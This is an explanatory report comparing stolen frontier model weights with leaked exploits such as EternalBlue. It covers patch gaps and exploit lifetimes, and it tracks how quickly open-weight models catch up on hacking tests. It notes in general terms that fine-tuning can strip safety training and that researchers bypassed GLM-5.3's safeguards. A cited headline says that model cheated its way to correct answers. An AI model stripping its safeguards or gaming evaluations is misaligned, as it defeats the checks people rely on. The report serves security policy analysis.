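# How Leaked Frontier Model Weights Differ from Leaked Exploits

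## What leaks when an exploit leaks, and what leaks when model weights leak?

An exploit is code that uses software flaws to break into or take control of a computer system. Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained artificial intelligence (AI) model. Intelligence agencies keep exploits secret but have sometimes lost control of them, and other states and then criminals have used the leaked exploits. AI companies also keep the weights of their strongest models secret, and people trying to predict the effects of such a model's theft often reason from past leaks of hacking tools. How well this comparison holds depends first on what leaks in each case.

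### Exploits

Suppose hospitals use a fictional program called Postern to receive scanned documents over the internet. Its programmers set aside memory for file names of up to 200 characters but forgot to make the program check that each name fits. When someone sends a document with a longer name, the extra characters overwrite the neighboring memory, where the program keeps track of what to do next. Most overlong names crash Postern, but a carefully built one makes the computer run commands that the sender has hidden in the name.

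The missing check is a vulnerability, a flaw that lets someone make software do what its makers did not allow. The code that builds and sends the malicious file name is an exploit. Some exploits combine several vulnerabilities. For instance, an attacker may need one flaw to get into a program and another to take over the rest of the machine.

Until Postern's maker releases a fix, the vulnerability is a zero-day, so named because the maker has had zero days to repair it. People also call an exploit that relies on such a flaw a zero-day. Suppose a researcher reports the missing check and the company publishes a corrected version, called a patch. The vulnerability then becomes an N-day, where N is the number of days since its disclosure. It remains open on every machine that still runs the old version. If one hospital installs the patch that night but another waits five months because it wants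 to test it first, the exploit still works at the second hospital during those months. The patch gap is the time between a fix becoming visible and its installation on a given machine.

After breaking in, an attacker who wants patient records still needs software that runs unnoticed on the captured machine, receives remote commands, copies files, collects passwords and reaches other computers on the network. Such software is called an attack framework, and it does not depend on any one vulnerability. Once every hospital has patched Postern, the exploit no longer works against them, but the framework will work just as well with a new exploit for some other program. A single leak can contain both an exploit and a framework, as did the leak that exposed EternalBlue, an exploit built by the US National Security Agency.

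Along with its code, a leaked exploit shows anyone who studies it that a particular flaw exists and where to find it. If the leak is public, the software's maker learns this along with the attackers and can start on a patch, but the maker may learn nothing if a thief takes the exploit and keeps quiet.

### Model weights

A language model is a very long calculation. Software cuts a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, turns them into numbers, and passes these through many layers of multiplication and addition. The weights are the numbers that the calculation multiplies by and adds. The last layer produces a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one of these tokens, adds it to the text, and runs the calculation again. Running a trained model this way is called inference. Training, which is far more expensive, sets the weights by adjusting them repeatedly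 until the model predicts its training data well.

Frontier models, which match or exceed the most capable models of their time, matter most here. RAND, an American research organization, interviewed 32 experts for its study of how to protect weights and put the size of a frontier model's weights in the terabytes (RAND, 2024). Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download, and their models are called open-weight models. Others keep the weights on their own servers and let customers send requests to the model.

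Anyone who has the file can also change the model by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a small amount of data. A hospital might fine-tune a model to draft discharge letters in its own format. The same technique can make a model stop refusing dangerous requests, so it matters where a model's safeguards are.

Developers build some safeguards into the weights by training the model to refuse certain requests. They run others outside the model, by filtering what goes in and comes out, monitoring for suspicious patterns of use, and banning accounts that break the rules. In testimony to the US Senate Judiciary Committee, Toner (2026) said the leading American companies use several layers of such measures against misuse "with mixed success".

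A thief who copies the weights does not get the outer checks, which run on the provider's servers. The trained refusals are copied with the weights, but they can be removed. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence on AI risks with contributions from over 100 experts, found that malicious users can undo an open-weight model's safety training by fine-tuning it, and that the same could be done to a stolen closed model. The thief could then distribute the unrestricted model at scale. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, lists this danger among the reasons to protect weights with special hardware.

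Besides the weights, RAND listed only two things a thief would need: computing power for inference and the architecture, which is the plan of the calculation that uses the weights. The architecture is harder to keep secret than the weights because it contains much less information and more employees have to know it. A thief might also work it out from the structure of the weights alone.

That list is short because it covers only the minimum needed to make the model produce text. A copied file does not contain the provider's serving software, which splits a model too large for one chip across many and answers many users at once. It also lacks the harness, the software that gives a model tools, memory and a way to act over many steps. With a harness, a model can search a network for weak points, read the results and try again, rather than only describe how to do so. A capable team can write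 or find replacements for both pieces, so a thief who lacks them needs more time and skill but can still benefit from the theft. The file does not include the training data either, which would hamper someone who wanted to build the next model from scratch but not someone content to use or fine-tune this one. The thief also has to find hardware to run the model.

### Three events that people call a leak

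A "leak" of an AI model can mean that somebody has copied the weights file. The owner then has no control over that copy. Bengio and colleagues point out that when developers release weights on purpose, hosting sites can take the file down but cannot reach the copies that people have already saved. The same is true of a stolen file. Only the holder can use a stolen copy unless it is published, which makes it available to everyone who can run it.

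People also speak of a leak, or of a stolen model, when outsiders get to use a model that never leaves its owner's servers. Criminals steal a company's credentials for a hosted model and resell the access, a practice known as LLMjacking, after "large language model". Greig (2026), in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*, reported findings by Google's security researchers of fraudulent charges above $100,000 in a single day, and of totals reaching $1 million at some organizations before they revoked the access. This differs from a weight leak because the owner can cut the intruders off, and until then the provider's filters and monitoring still apply to their requests. The unauthorized access to Anthropic's Claude Mythos model in April 2026 also let outsiders use the model without obtaining its weights.

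Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. An outsider sends a model a very large number of requests and trains a second model on the answers. The second model acquires some of the first one's ability but has its own weights. This requires no break-in and can be done through ordinary accounts. MeriTalk reported that US agencies issued a warning in September 2026 about campaigns of this kind by Chinese companies. Closing the accounts stops the outsider from collecting more answers, but it doesn't remove the ability the second model has already acquired.

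An outsider gets the whole model, free of its owner's control, only by obtaining a copy of the weights file. Here, "stolen weights" always refers to this event, which is the one to compare with a leaked exploit.

### The record so far

Two authoritative sources seem to disagree about how often model weights have leaked. RAND wrote in 2024 that at least one of the most capable models of its time, and arguably two, had irreversibly leaked. Bengio and colleagues wrote that as of December 2025 there was no confirmed, publicly documented case of weight theft.

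Both can be right, because weights can leak without an intruder stealing them. RAND's examples were LLaMA, which Meta was sending to researchers who applied for it, and a model that became known as Miqu, which the French company Mistral had given to early customers. The files appear to have spread from people who had received them legitimately, without a break-in at either company. Bengio and colleagues list theft and leakage as separate ways closed weights can get out, and their statement about the record covers only theft. As of the end of 2025, nobody had publicly confirmed that an attacker had broken into a frontier developer and taken its weights.

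No confirmed case of that kind appears to have emerged in the year since. The nearest is a pair of breaches in October 2026 at Fireworks AI, a company that runs models for more than 10,000 business customers. Intruders first used the company's internal credentials to get into customer accounts, and later that month they got in through an outside cloud provider that hosted its development machines. According to Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026), Fireworks acknowledged that the intruders had reached "secrets, datasets and incomplete models" for a limited set of accounts.

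The seriousness of that last item is unclear. Two reports in Chinese, *警惕AI資安風險* (林, 2026) and *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报* (杨, 2026), describe it as incomplete or unfinished model weights, which could mean partly trained models or only fragments of files. None of these reports names a frontier developer among the victims. At least one customer, the software company Notion, used Fireworks to run open-weight models, as Greig noted, and those weights are free to download anyway. The case does show that criminals who break in to resell access may also come across weights, so one intrusion can involve two of the events that "leak" covers.

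Mistral has also had code leaked. *Mistral denies a fresh security breach* (Amir, 2026) reported in September that code on sale closely resembled material from a leak in May, and that the company denied a new breach. Source code is valuable to a competitor, but it does not contain the model's weights.

The public record contains no confirmed thefts, but that is a poor guide to how many have taken place. Copying a file leaves the original in place, so the owner may not notice. A government that had obtained a rival's model would have good reason to keep it secret, and a company that discovered the loss might also prefer to say nothing. Even an honest early account can be wrong. 林 recounts that Fireworks' first notice reported no sign of unauthorized access to customers' models or datasets, which the company corrected about a month later. Bengio and colleagues write that AI data centers may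 be unable to withstand the most sophisticated attackers, and that some developers have made no public commitments on security.

### Why people reason from leaked exploits

No theft of a frontier model has been confirmed, so predictions about the effects of one have to rest on comparisons, and leaked exploits are an obvious choice. Exploits and weights are both files that are expensive to make and almost free to copy. A working exploit for well-defended software can take skilled people months to develop. Weights cost even more. RAND cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, and Bengio and colleagues put the cost of developing leading models in the hundreds of millions of dollars.

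By comparison, a two-terabyte file takes about four and a half hours to transfer at one gigabit per second. That is slower than sending an exploit, which may fit in an email, and RAND thought the size of weights makes their theft easier to notice or prevent. But stealing either one saves the thief a great deal. RAND estimated that inference cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens. At that price, the reported cost of training GPT-4 would have paid for more than 15 trillion tokens of output, and someone who steals the weights can spend a sum like that entirely on using the model.

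The similarity in cost explains why the loss of either file is so hard to undo, but what happens afterwards differs because the two files do different things. An exploit relies on a flaw in someone else's software and can stop being useful when that software changes. Model weights don't depend on such a flaw, so anyone with the hardware to run them can keep getting output of the same quality.

The comparison can therefore hold on one point and fail on another. The most obvious difference is how each leak loses its value over time. An exploit stops working on each machine as that machine is patched, whereas a stolen model loses its special value only as better models become available to everyone. The thief's head start is the period in which the thief has a capability that no freely downloadable model yet offers, and its length may have little to do with the length of a patch gap. A model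 that can write exploits might also supply new ones as quickly as patches remove the old. The range of uses differs too. An exploit for Postern opens machines that run Postern, while a model can be used for anything it has learned to do.

Hacking tools have been commoditized, meaning that tools once held by a few skilled actors have become cheap and easy for many to use. Whether the same would happen to a stolen model depends on how much it costs to run and whether the thief has any reason to share it. It also depends on defenders, who can patch the software a leaked exploit attacks but have no patch to install against a copied model.

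## How long does a leaked exploit stay useful?

An exploit stops working when somebody repairs the flaw it depends on, and whoever holds the exploit has little control over when that happens. The maker of Postern, the fictional hospital program, might find the missing check on file names in its own testing, or an outside researcher might report it. For reasons unrelated to security, a programmer might rewrite the part of Postern that receives documents and remove the flaw without knowing it was there. If the maker abandons Postern, the flaw stays as long as anyone runs the program.

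An exploit can work on every machine that runs the software until the maker learns of the flaw, which often takes years. Once a patch comes out, the number of vulnerable machines can fall quickly. A public leak reveals the flaw to the maker at once. If the exploit is stolen quietly, the flaw stays secret for the time being, but two parties now hold the exploit and either may reveal it by using it.

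### How long flaws stay secret

Few people outside intelligence agencies and their suppliers know how long secret exploits last. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), another RAND study, used records of 207 zero-day exploits from 2002 to 2016. The records came from a private group of vulnerability researchers, which Ablon and Bogart code-named BUSBY. For each exploit, they checked whether anyone had since made the underlying vulnerability public.

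By March 2016, outsiders had made 75 of the vulnerabilities public, nearly all of them with a security patch, and BUSBY had disclosed another eight. Seventy-nine were still secret, including 13 in products that their makers no longer maintained. Rewrites of the code had removed 21 from current versions without anyone reporting a flaw. The status of the other 24 was uncertain.

To estimate how long secrecy lasts, Ablon and Bogart took the 127 exploits that had a known discovery date and were either still secret or publicly exposed. A quarter had become public within 1.51 years of discovery and half within 5.07 years, while a quarter would be expected to stay secret for more than 9.53 years. The mean was 6.9 years, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 5.39 to 8.84 years. Ablon and Bogart calculated both by assuming that the risk of exposure stays constant from year to year, because about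 half of the 127 exploits were still secret when the records ended. The median of 5.07 years doesn't need that assumption and is safer to quote.

The study's other well-known figure is a yearly rediscovery rate of 5.7 percent. This is roughly the median share of its stockpile that an agency would throw out if it checked once a year and discarded whatever had become public. The share varied a good deal between years. With a check every 90 days, the median was 0.87 percent, and over the whole 14 years outsiders exposed about 40 percent.

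The yearly rate of 5.7 percent looks too low given the mean life of 6.9 years. A constant risk that produced that mean would be about 13 percent a year, more than twice as high. At least part of the gap arises because the yearly rate included exploits of uncertain status and those whose flaws had disappeared when code was rewritten, while the estimate of lifetimes left them out. So 5.7 percent is probably too low an estimate of the chance that outsiders will expose a particular secret exploit within a year.

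None of these figures measures how long an exploit stays useful. Ablon and Bogart counted an exploit as dead once its vulnerability was public, even though, as they acknowledge, most attacks use vulnerabilities that are already public. Hall and Rowe (2018), in *Options for Persistence of Cyberweapons*, point out that the study left out the period before users install a patch, when the exploit still works on their machines. The figures also don't count cases in which a rival agency finds the same flaw and keeps it secret, which is what critics of government stockpiles worry about most, according to Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate*. They are also of little use for judging theft, because none of the researchers Ablon and Bogart interviewed believed they had lost an exploit through a leak.

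BUSBY's experience may also be unusual. In a talk about the study, Ablon (2017) warned that its results apply only to similar collections. Brown, of the exploit seller Exodus, told Motherboard that the average shelf life was closer to one year, with a maximum of three (*Zero Day Exploits Rarely Discovered By More Than One Group, Study Finds*). BUSBY's own records offer slight support for a shorter life. The group had bought nine of its exploits from outsiders, and the seven that became public lasted only 521 days on average. Nine is a very small sample, but exploits for sale may well become useless sooner than those a skilled team finds and keeps to itself.

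The records also end in 2016, long before AI models could find serious flaws. In February 2026, Schneier on Security's *LLMs are Getting a Lot Better and Faster* quoted an account of Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, finding high-severity vulnerabilities without special tools or prompting. The model read code much as a human researcher would and looked at past fixes to find similar mistakes. If many people run such models over the same popular software, they should find each other's secret flaws more often than BUSBY's rivals did.

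d'Antoine (2026), in *Introducing the Half-Day*, gives this situation a name. A half-day is technically still a zero-day, because the maker doesn't know about it, but it sits in software that AI models search so heavily that its owner has to expect a short life. d'Antoine heads Margin Research, a firm in the exploit trade, and offers an argument rather than a measurement. Early counts suggest that AI-found flaws reach the public record slowly. According to Joos (2026), in *AI finds plenty of security flaws*, Anthropic's Project Glasswing had produced more than 23,000 findings but only 126 published entries. Still, an exploit can lose its secrecy well before the public hears of the flaw, since a private report to the maker is enough to start work on a patch. The mean of 6.9 years is best treated as a figure from before AI bug-finding, and today's is probably lower for widely used software.

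### Whether to use an exploit or save it

The owner of an exploit may reveal it by using it, but if they wait, someone may fix the flaw first. *Timing of cyber conflict* (Axelrod and Iliev, 2014) gives a formula for this choice that also shows how a leak changes an exploit's value.

The model is divided into periods of equal length, such as a year. Each year, the owner sees what is at stake and either uses the exploit or waits. The owner knows how likely different stakes are in future years but not when they will come. *Persistence* (P) is the probability that an exploit left unused this year will still work next year. *Stealth* (S) is the probability that an exploit used this year will still work next year. A gain next year is worth a little less than the same gain today, so the model multiplies it by a discount factor w, which Axelrod and Iliev set at 0.9.

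The owner picks a threshold, T, and uses the exploit whenever the stakes are at least that high. Let p be the probability that the stakes reach T in a given year, and G the average stakes in the years when they do. The value of the exploit, V, is then

V = p(G + wSV) + (1 − p)wPV.

The first part covers a year in which the owner uses the exploit: the owner gains G and, with probability S, still has a working exploit next year. The second covers a year of waiting, which brings no gain but leaves the exploit intact with probability P. Solving for V gives

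V = pG / [1 − wP + pw(P − S)].

Suppose a die roll sets each year's stakes, from 1 to 6. RAND's data suggest that a secret exploit had a persistence of around 0.9. If using an exploit halves its chance of lasting the year, as in Axelrod and Iliev's example, S is 0.45. If the owner waits for a 3 or higher, p is 4/6 and G is 4.5, the average of 3, 4, 5 and 6. The top of the formula is then 3 and the bottom is 1 − 0.81 + 0.27, or 0.46, so the exploit is worth 6.52.

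Now suppose that the exploit leaks, the maker issues a patch, and persistence against the owner's targets falls to 0.4 and stealth to 0.2. Axelrod and Iliev's table gives these values for each policy:

| Use the exploit when the stakes are at least | Value while secret (P = 0.9) | Value after a leak (P = 0.4) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (always) | 5.88 | **4.27** |
| 2 | 6.32 | 4.22 |
| 3 | **6.52** | 3.95 |
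| 4 | 6.37 | 3.42 |
| 5 | 5.64 | 2.62 |
| 6 | 3.88 | 1.49 |

While the exploit is secret, the owner does best to ignore stakes of 1 and 2. After the leak, the owner does best to use it immediately, whatever the stakes, and the exploit is worth about a third less. The figure of 0.4 is only an illustration, but in general, an owner has less reason to save an exploit that is less likely to survive until next year.

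Greater stealth also favors early use, because an owner who can attack without revealing the exploit loses little by doing so. The possibility of rare, very large stakes favors waiting. If the six faces of the die are worth 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32, then under the formula the owner of the secret exploit should wait for at least a 16. The leak then cuts the exploit's value nearly in half, from 24.6 to 13.2. A government saving an exploit for a crisis is in a similar position. Criminals who steal card numbers face much the same stakes every day, and Axelrod and Iliev conclude that they should use an exploit as soon and as long as they can. A leak therefore does the most harm to an owner who is waiting for high stakes, and it gives the exploit to people who have no reason to wait.

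Axelrod and Iliev also worked out that when more people hunt for flaws, persistence falls, so owners use their exploits sooner and each exploit sells for less. Writing twelve years later, d'Antoine describes a similar market, in which suppliers and customers must hurry because a rival or the maker may find the same flaw at any time.

Axelrod and Iliev model an exploit with only one owner and leave the case of several for future work. A public leak creates thousands of owners, each with an extra reason to attack early, because anyone else's attack may push victims into patching. The model also lets an exploit's persistence vary by target. An exploit will usually last longer against a target that neglects its updates than against one that installs them promptly, and after a leak this difference matters more than anything else.

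### How much a patch ends

In *A Matter of Time*, Smeets argues that cyberweapons can do harm for a shorter time than other weapons. How long they last depends on the kind of vulnerability they exploit, the access they need, what they do once inside, the attacker's skill and the defender's habits. Smeets thinks this short lifespan favors great powers and may help explain why states use cyberweapons less often than they hack for espionage.

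Hall and Rowe distinguish single-use weapons, which stop working because someone has used them, from perishable ones, which lose their effect over time even if nobody does. Writers on the subject often confuse the two. Hall and Rowe accept that exploits are perishable but argue that many are far from single-use. A first attack can end an exploit's usefulness only after the victim notices the attack, somebody works out which flaw it used, the software's maker writes and tests a patch, and every user installs it. Hall and Rowe cite earlier research which found that zero-day attacks went on for an average of 312 days before anyone discovered them.

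Hall and Rowe's examples show how long users can take to install a patch. Heartbleed was a flaw in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. When its patch came out in April 2014, some 600,000 websites were at risk, and only half of them had installed it two months later. A search in January 2017 still found almost 200,000 vulnerable devices. Hall and Rowe list some understandable reasons for such delays. Updates interrupt work, some require several restarts, and many organizations want to test a patch before they trust it.

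Attackers can begin exploiting a flaw within days of its patch. On November 11, 2014, Microsoft patched a flaw in its Object Linking and Embedding technology, which lets one Windows program use content from another. Somebody published an exploit for it the next day, and evidence of attacks had appeared by November 14. Anyone can compare the old and new versions of a program to see what a patch changed, and AI models can now help with this. Attackers who have leaked, working exploit code don't need to do that work.

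Recent figures suggest that attacks are starting earlier relative to disclosure, but they disagree about the timing. Joos reports counts by VulnCheck, a company that tracks exploited vulnerabilities. In the first half of 2026, the median time from disclosure to the first confirmed attack was 80 days, down from 120 a year earlier, and about 23 percent of the exploited flaws were attacked on or before the day of disclosure. IT Brief New Zealand cites a project called Zero Day Clock, which found that the mean time had fallen from 21.5 days in 2025 to minus eight hours in July 2026, and that more than 80 percent of the exploits it tracked were zero-days. A few attacks that began long before disclosure can lower a mean sharply without affecting a median, but shares of 23 and 80 percent can hardly describe the same set of flaws. Neither tracker measures when attacks stop, which depends on the people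 who run the vulnerable machines.

### EternalBlue

EternalBlue exploited a flaw in the Windows software for sharing files and printers over a network. The exploit was kept secret for a long time and then stolen. The flaw was patched before the exploit leaked publicly, and the exploit's usefulness then declined very slowly. Most of this history can be dated exactly.

The NSA reportedly used EternalBlue for five years. IBTimes UK's *Did the NSA know it was hacked?* cites a Washington Post report in which a former official called the intelligence from the exploit "unreal". The same report described unease inside the agency. According to Techdirt's *NSA Was Concerned About Power Of Windows Exploit* (2017), some officials discussed whether the flaw was so dangerous that they should tell Microsoft. EternalBlue had great stealth in Axelrod and Iliev's sense, meaning that the agency could use it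 repeatedly without losing it. The agency therefore had little reason to save it for later and a strong reason not to disclose it.

After the NSA learned that somebody had stolen the tool, it warned Microsoft. On March 14, 2017, Microsoft released a patch, in security bulletin MS17-010, for every version of Windows it then supported. Goodin notes in *Fearing Shadow Brokers Leak NSA Reported Critical Flaw To Microsoft* that the officials who gave the warning did not tell the public how serious the flaw was. MS17-010 would have looked like a routine Windows update to most administrators.

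On April 14, 31 days after the patch had made EternalBlue an N-day, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published the exploit's code along with other NSA tools. Anyone could now download an exploit that the agency had relied on for years.

WannaCry began to spread on May 12, 59 days after the patch and 28 days after the leak. It was a worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine, and it spread using EternalBlue. By Verdict's count, it encrypted files on more than 200,000 computers and demanded payment in Bitcoin to unlock them. NotPetya followed on June 27, 105 days after the patch, using EternalBlue and another exploit from the leak, EternalRomance. Baram, in *The Theft and Reuse of Advanced Offensive Cyber Weapons*, attributes WannaCry to North Korea and NotPetya to Russia. By that account, two states had used the NSA's exploit within eleven weeks of the leak.

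Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, compared the leak to the US military "having some of its Tomahawk missiles stolen", in a blog post quoted by Fortune (2017). Vice's *It's Time to Stop Comparing Exploits to Physical Weapons* objected that the comparison fails because Microsoft could patch the flaw. The NSA told Microsoft about the flaw, and Microsoft released a patch for every supported version before the thieves published the exploit. For the missiles to be comparable, their manufacturer would have needed a way to disable them remotely after the theft.

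Vice is right that this remedy is unusual, but Smith's comparison still holds for everyone who had not installed the patch. EternalBlue was close to a best case for defenders, because the NSA discovered the theft and Microsoft learned of the flaw in time to release a patch a month before the leak. Even so, two of the most destructive cyberattacks on record used the exploit. If the Shadow Brokers had published it in February, every Windows machine running the vulnerable software would have been open to attack while Microsoft was still writing the fix.

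Hall and Rowe cite a July 12 scan of 80 million internet addresses, which found 50,000 systems that still had the flaw four months after the patch. That is fewer than one in a thousand, but such a scan can't reach machines inside company networks, where WannaCry and NotPetya did much of their spreading. Two years after the leak, Trend Micro's *Putting the Eternal in EternalBlue* found that WannaCry still accounted for more detections than all other ransomware families combined. Around the same time, Verdict reported that use of EternalBlue was at a peak even as WannaCry declined, because other attackers were using the exploit in their own malware.

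The decline became clearer after that. WannaCry detections fell from 233,000 in 2020 to 100,000 in 2021, according to IT Pro's *WannaCry's ghost is still wreaking havoc five years on*, and Trend Micro's data showed a similar trend. In 2022 a contributor to the SANS Internet Storm Center, a volunteer service that monitors attacks, estimated that thousands of systems exposed to the internet probably still lacked the patch.

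WannaCry is still circulating. Kaspersky's *IT threat evolution in Q2 2026. Non-mobile statistics* reports that it accounted for 7.14 percent of the Kaspersky users who encountered ransomware that quarter, more than any other named family. The share was 5.87 percent in Kaspersky's first-quarter report and 7.08 percent in its report for the third quarter of 2025. Because these are shares, they don't show whether the number of attacks is rising or falling. They also count attempts that Kaspersky's software detected, whether or not EternalBlue would have worked on the machine. A worm spreads without anyone directing it, so a few forgotten infected computers can keep attacking others for years.

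How long EternalBlue stayed useful depends on who was using it. An intelligence agency targeting a well-run ministry could expect it to stop working there within weeks of the patch. Criminals willing to attack anyone still had plenty of targets two years later, and a few seem to remain after nine years. The exploit has become much less valuable in that time, but there is no clear date when it stopped being useful.

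### Attack frameworks last longer

An attack framework, the software that controls a machine after a break-in, doesn't lose its usefulness in this way. The best-known example is Cobalt Strike, a commercial product that security firms buy to test their clients' defenses by attacking them with permission. The tester puts a small program on a captured computer, and the program contacts a server at intervals to collect commands and send back results. This is equally useful to criminals, many of whom run cracked copies with the license check removed.

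Cobalt Strike does what ordinary remote administration software does, on a machine the attacker has already broken into by other means, so no Windows patch stops it from working. It went on sale in 2012, and police were still pursuing cracked copies in 2024. Recorded Future's *H1 2026 Malware and Vulnerability Trends* (2026) counted 215 vulnerabilities that attackers were actively exploiting in the first half of 2026, 34 percent more than a year earlier. Attackers need a steady supply of new ways to break in, but they can keep using the same tool once inside.

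Defenders have no flaw to patch, so they have targeted the copies and the servers that control them. In June 2024 police forces from several countries, led by Britain's National Crime Agency, got internet companies to take down nearly 600 addresses connected with cracked copies of Cobalt Strike. Fortra, the company that owns Cobalt Strike, said in March 2025 that the number of unauthorized copies it could observe had fallen by 80 percent in two years. Fortra has an interest in a low number, and some criminals may have hidden their servers better or changed tools. But a fall anywhere near that size shows that a durable tool can become much harder to use. Keeping it that way takes continual work, because a criminal who loses a server still has the file and can rent another.

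Defenders can also look for the framework on their own machines. Antivirus companies publish signatures, which are distinctive byte sequences that identify known malware. Hall and Rowe note that malware becomes much less effective once its signature is published, and that attackers respond by disguising the code so it no longer matches. A cracked copy therefore gradually becomes easier to detect unless someone keeps adapting it. But the framework's owner has no complete fix to offer every potential victim, like the one released on March 14, 2017.

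Stolen model weights resemble Cobalt Strike more than EternalBlue in how long they stay useful, and they may be even harder to suppress. An attacker has to place part of Cobalt Strike on the victim's computer, where the victim can find it. But a thief can run a model entirely on private machines, so defenders would see only what the thief did with the output.

A cracked copy of Cobalt Strike can also become less useful even if defenders do nothing. Free frameworks such as Sliver now offer much of the same functionality, so attackers have less reason to look for a pirated copy.

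## Do stolen model weights lose their value over time?

Stolen model weights keep working, but they lose value once people can get an equally good model without stealing it. A pirated copy of Cobalt Strike loses value in much the same way. How soon this happens to stolen weights depends mostly on the companies that publish open-weight models. In 2026, most estimates put the best open-weight models three to seven months behind the best closed ones.

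### Why nobody can patch a stolen model

A patch for Postern disables an exploit by fixing the bug that the exploit relies on. But a model's usefulness comes from the weights file itself, and the developer can't change a stolen copy.

Developers often change their own copies of a model. A developer that discovers its hosted model is helping criminals can retrain the model, add a filter, ban the customers or withdraw the model. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 study from the UK government's AI Security Institute, notes that a developer who publishes weights permanently loses these options. A developer whose weights are stolen also loses them for the stolen copy.

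The Chinese company Z.ai (also known as Zhipu AI) ran into this limit with its model GLM-5.3. According to KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026), Z.ai presented the model on August 14, 2026 but held back the weights because the model had become better at finding security flaws than planned, and the company wanted to harden it first. Z.ai published the weights on August 28, after two weeks of preparation that a company wouldn't get if its weights were stolen. In Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Z.ai acknowledged that it would have no control over how people modified or used the weights after release. A month after the release, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues used simple techniques to get past the model's safeguards in 64 to 100 percent of simulated attempts, as described in Anthropic's study *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (2026). Z.ai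 can train stronger refusals into its next model, but it can't add them to copies that people have already saved.

Many machines install software updates automatically, so a patch protects even people who do nothing. A stolen model, by contrast, changes only if the thief changes it. AISI counts the same permanence as a benefit for legitimate users of open-weight models, since no provider can alter or retire a model they have come to rely on.

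### What lasts and what ages

Suppose a stolen model can find the missing check on file names in Postern's source code within an hour. If the thief runs the same weights on the same hardware in 2031, the model will find that mistake in the same code just as quickly. Events elsewhere don't reduce this absolute ability. But the thief's advantage is the difference between what the stolen model can do and what other people's models can do, so it shrinks whenever somebody else gets a better model.

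Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines the results of many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In May 2026, GPT-5.5 Pro, which OpenAI had released in April, scored about 159. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that by October Google's Gemini 4 Argon had reached 166 and two other models had scored higher still. A copy of GPT-5.5 Pro stolen in April would have been unchanged in October, but it would no longer have been among the best models.

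Some of what a model has learned goes out of date. The weights contain nothing about events after the training data ends, such as the disclosure of a new vulnerability. If Postern's maker renames half the program's functions next year, an older model will write code that calls them by their old names. For software this is mostly a nuisance, since the thief can give the model the current manual or let it search the web. It matters more when the thief wants a quick answer from the model alone, or doesn't realize that the answer is out of date.

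A stolen model also becomes less compatible with new software over time. A model learns during training to call tools in particular formats and to handle texts up to a certain length. Developers in 2028 will design harnesses for that year's models, and an older model may work badly with them. The thief can keep the old harness, write an adapter or fine-tune the model. All of this takes work, but the loss is gradual and the thief can repair much of it.

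### How quickly free models catch up

Stolen weights stop giving a thief an advantage once anyone can freely download a model that does the same things. AISI measured how far these open models lagged behind closed ones in hacking. It gave both kinds 70 short tasks in areas such as finding vulnerabilities, attacking websites, cryptography and reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its source code). Eighteen tasks suited someone with a technical background but little security experience, eight suited an expert with more than ten years of security experience, and the other 44 were in between. Each model had five attempts at each task.

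The best open-weight model was Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026. It did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, both released in February, so it was four months behind. DeepSeek's V4-Pro matched a closed model released five months earlier.

AISI also tested whether the models could carry out a long attack on their own. It used a simulated company network of about 20 machines, called The Last Ones. The full attack has 32 steps, and AISI estimates it would take a human expert around 20 hours. On average over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, a model a little less than seven months older. AISI treats this as weaker evidence than the results on short tasks because it has only a few such networks. It also can't tell whether a model stalls because it lacks hacking skill or because it loses track of a long plan.

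AISI based its range of four to seven months on these results. Its internal tests had found a lag of six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

AISI warned against assuming that this pace would continue. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 brought some of the largest jumps in hacking ability AISI had measured. GLM-5.2 had caught up only with models from before those jumps, so its result did not indicate how soon an open-weight model would match Mythos Preview.

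The next open-weight model seemed to justify the warning. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July. They gave it 41 known vulnerabilities in the engine that runs web pages' code in Chrome and asked it to write exploits. CAISI (2026) reported that Kimi K3 never ran code of its choice on the target, while the strongest models did so for an average of 20 of the 41. On The Last Ones, it reached step 17 on average, against 28.5 for the strongest American models, though it completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts.

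GLM-5.3 followed a month later. By the developer's own figures, which KIberblick reproduced, it scored 54.4 on the exploit-writing test where CAISI had measured 32 percent for Kimi K3. Fasano and colleagues judged that GLM-5.3, like Mythos Preview, was strong at building complete exploits without human help. The security company Irregular found it less impressive at long attacks. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that it completed three of Irregular's 13 multistage scenarios at least once. This was still the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model, and it followed a pattern Irregular had first seen in GPT-5.2, a closed model from December 2025.

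Epoch AI has estimated the lag for AI ability in general as well as for hacking. It found an average general lag of four months between January and late May 2026, up from three months between January 2023 and October 2025. In October 2026, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* compared GLM-5.3 with earlier closed models on a separate index of hacking ability. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) put Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the closed frontier on December 3, and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind.

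### Why the estimates differ

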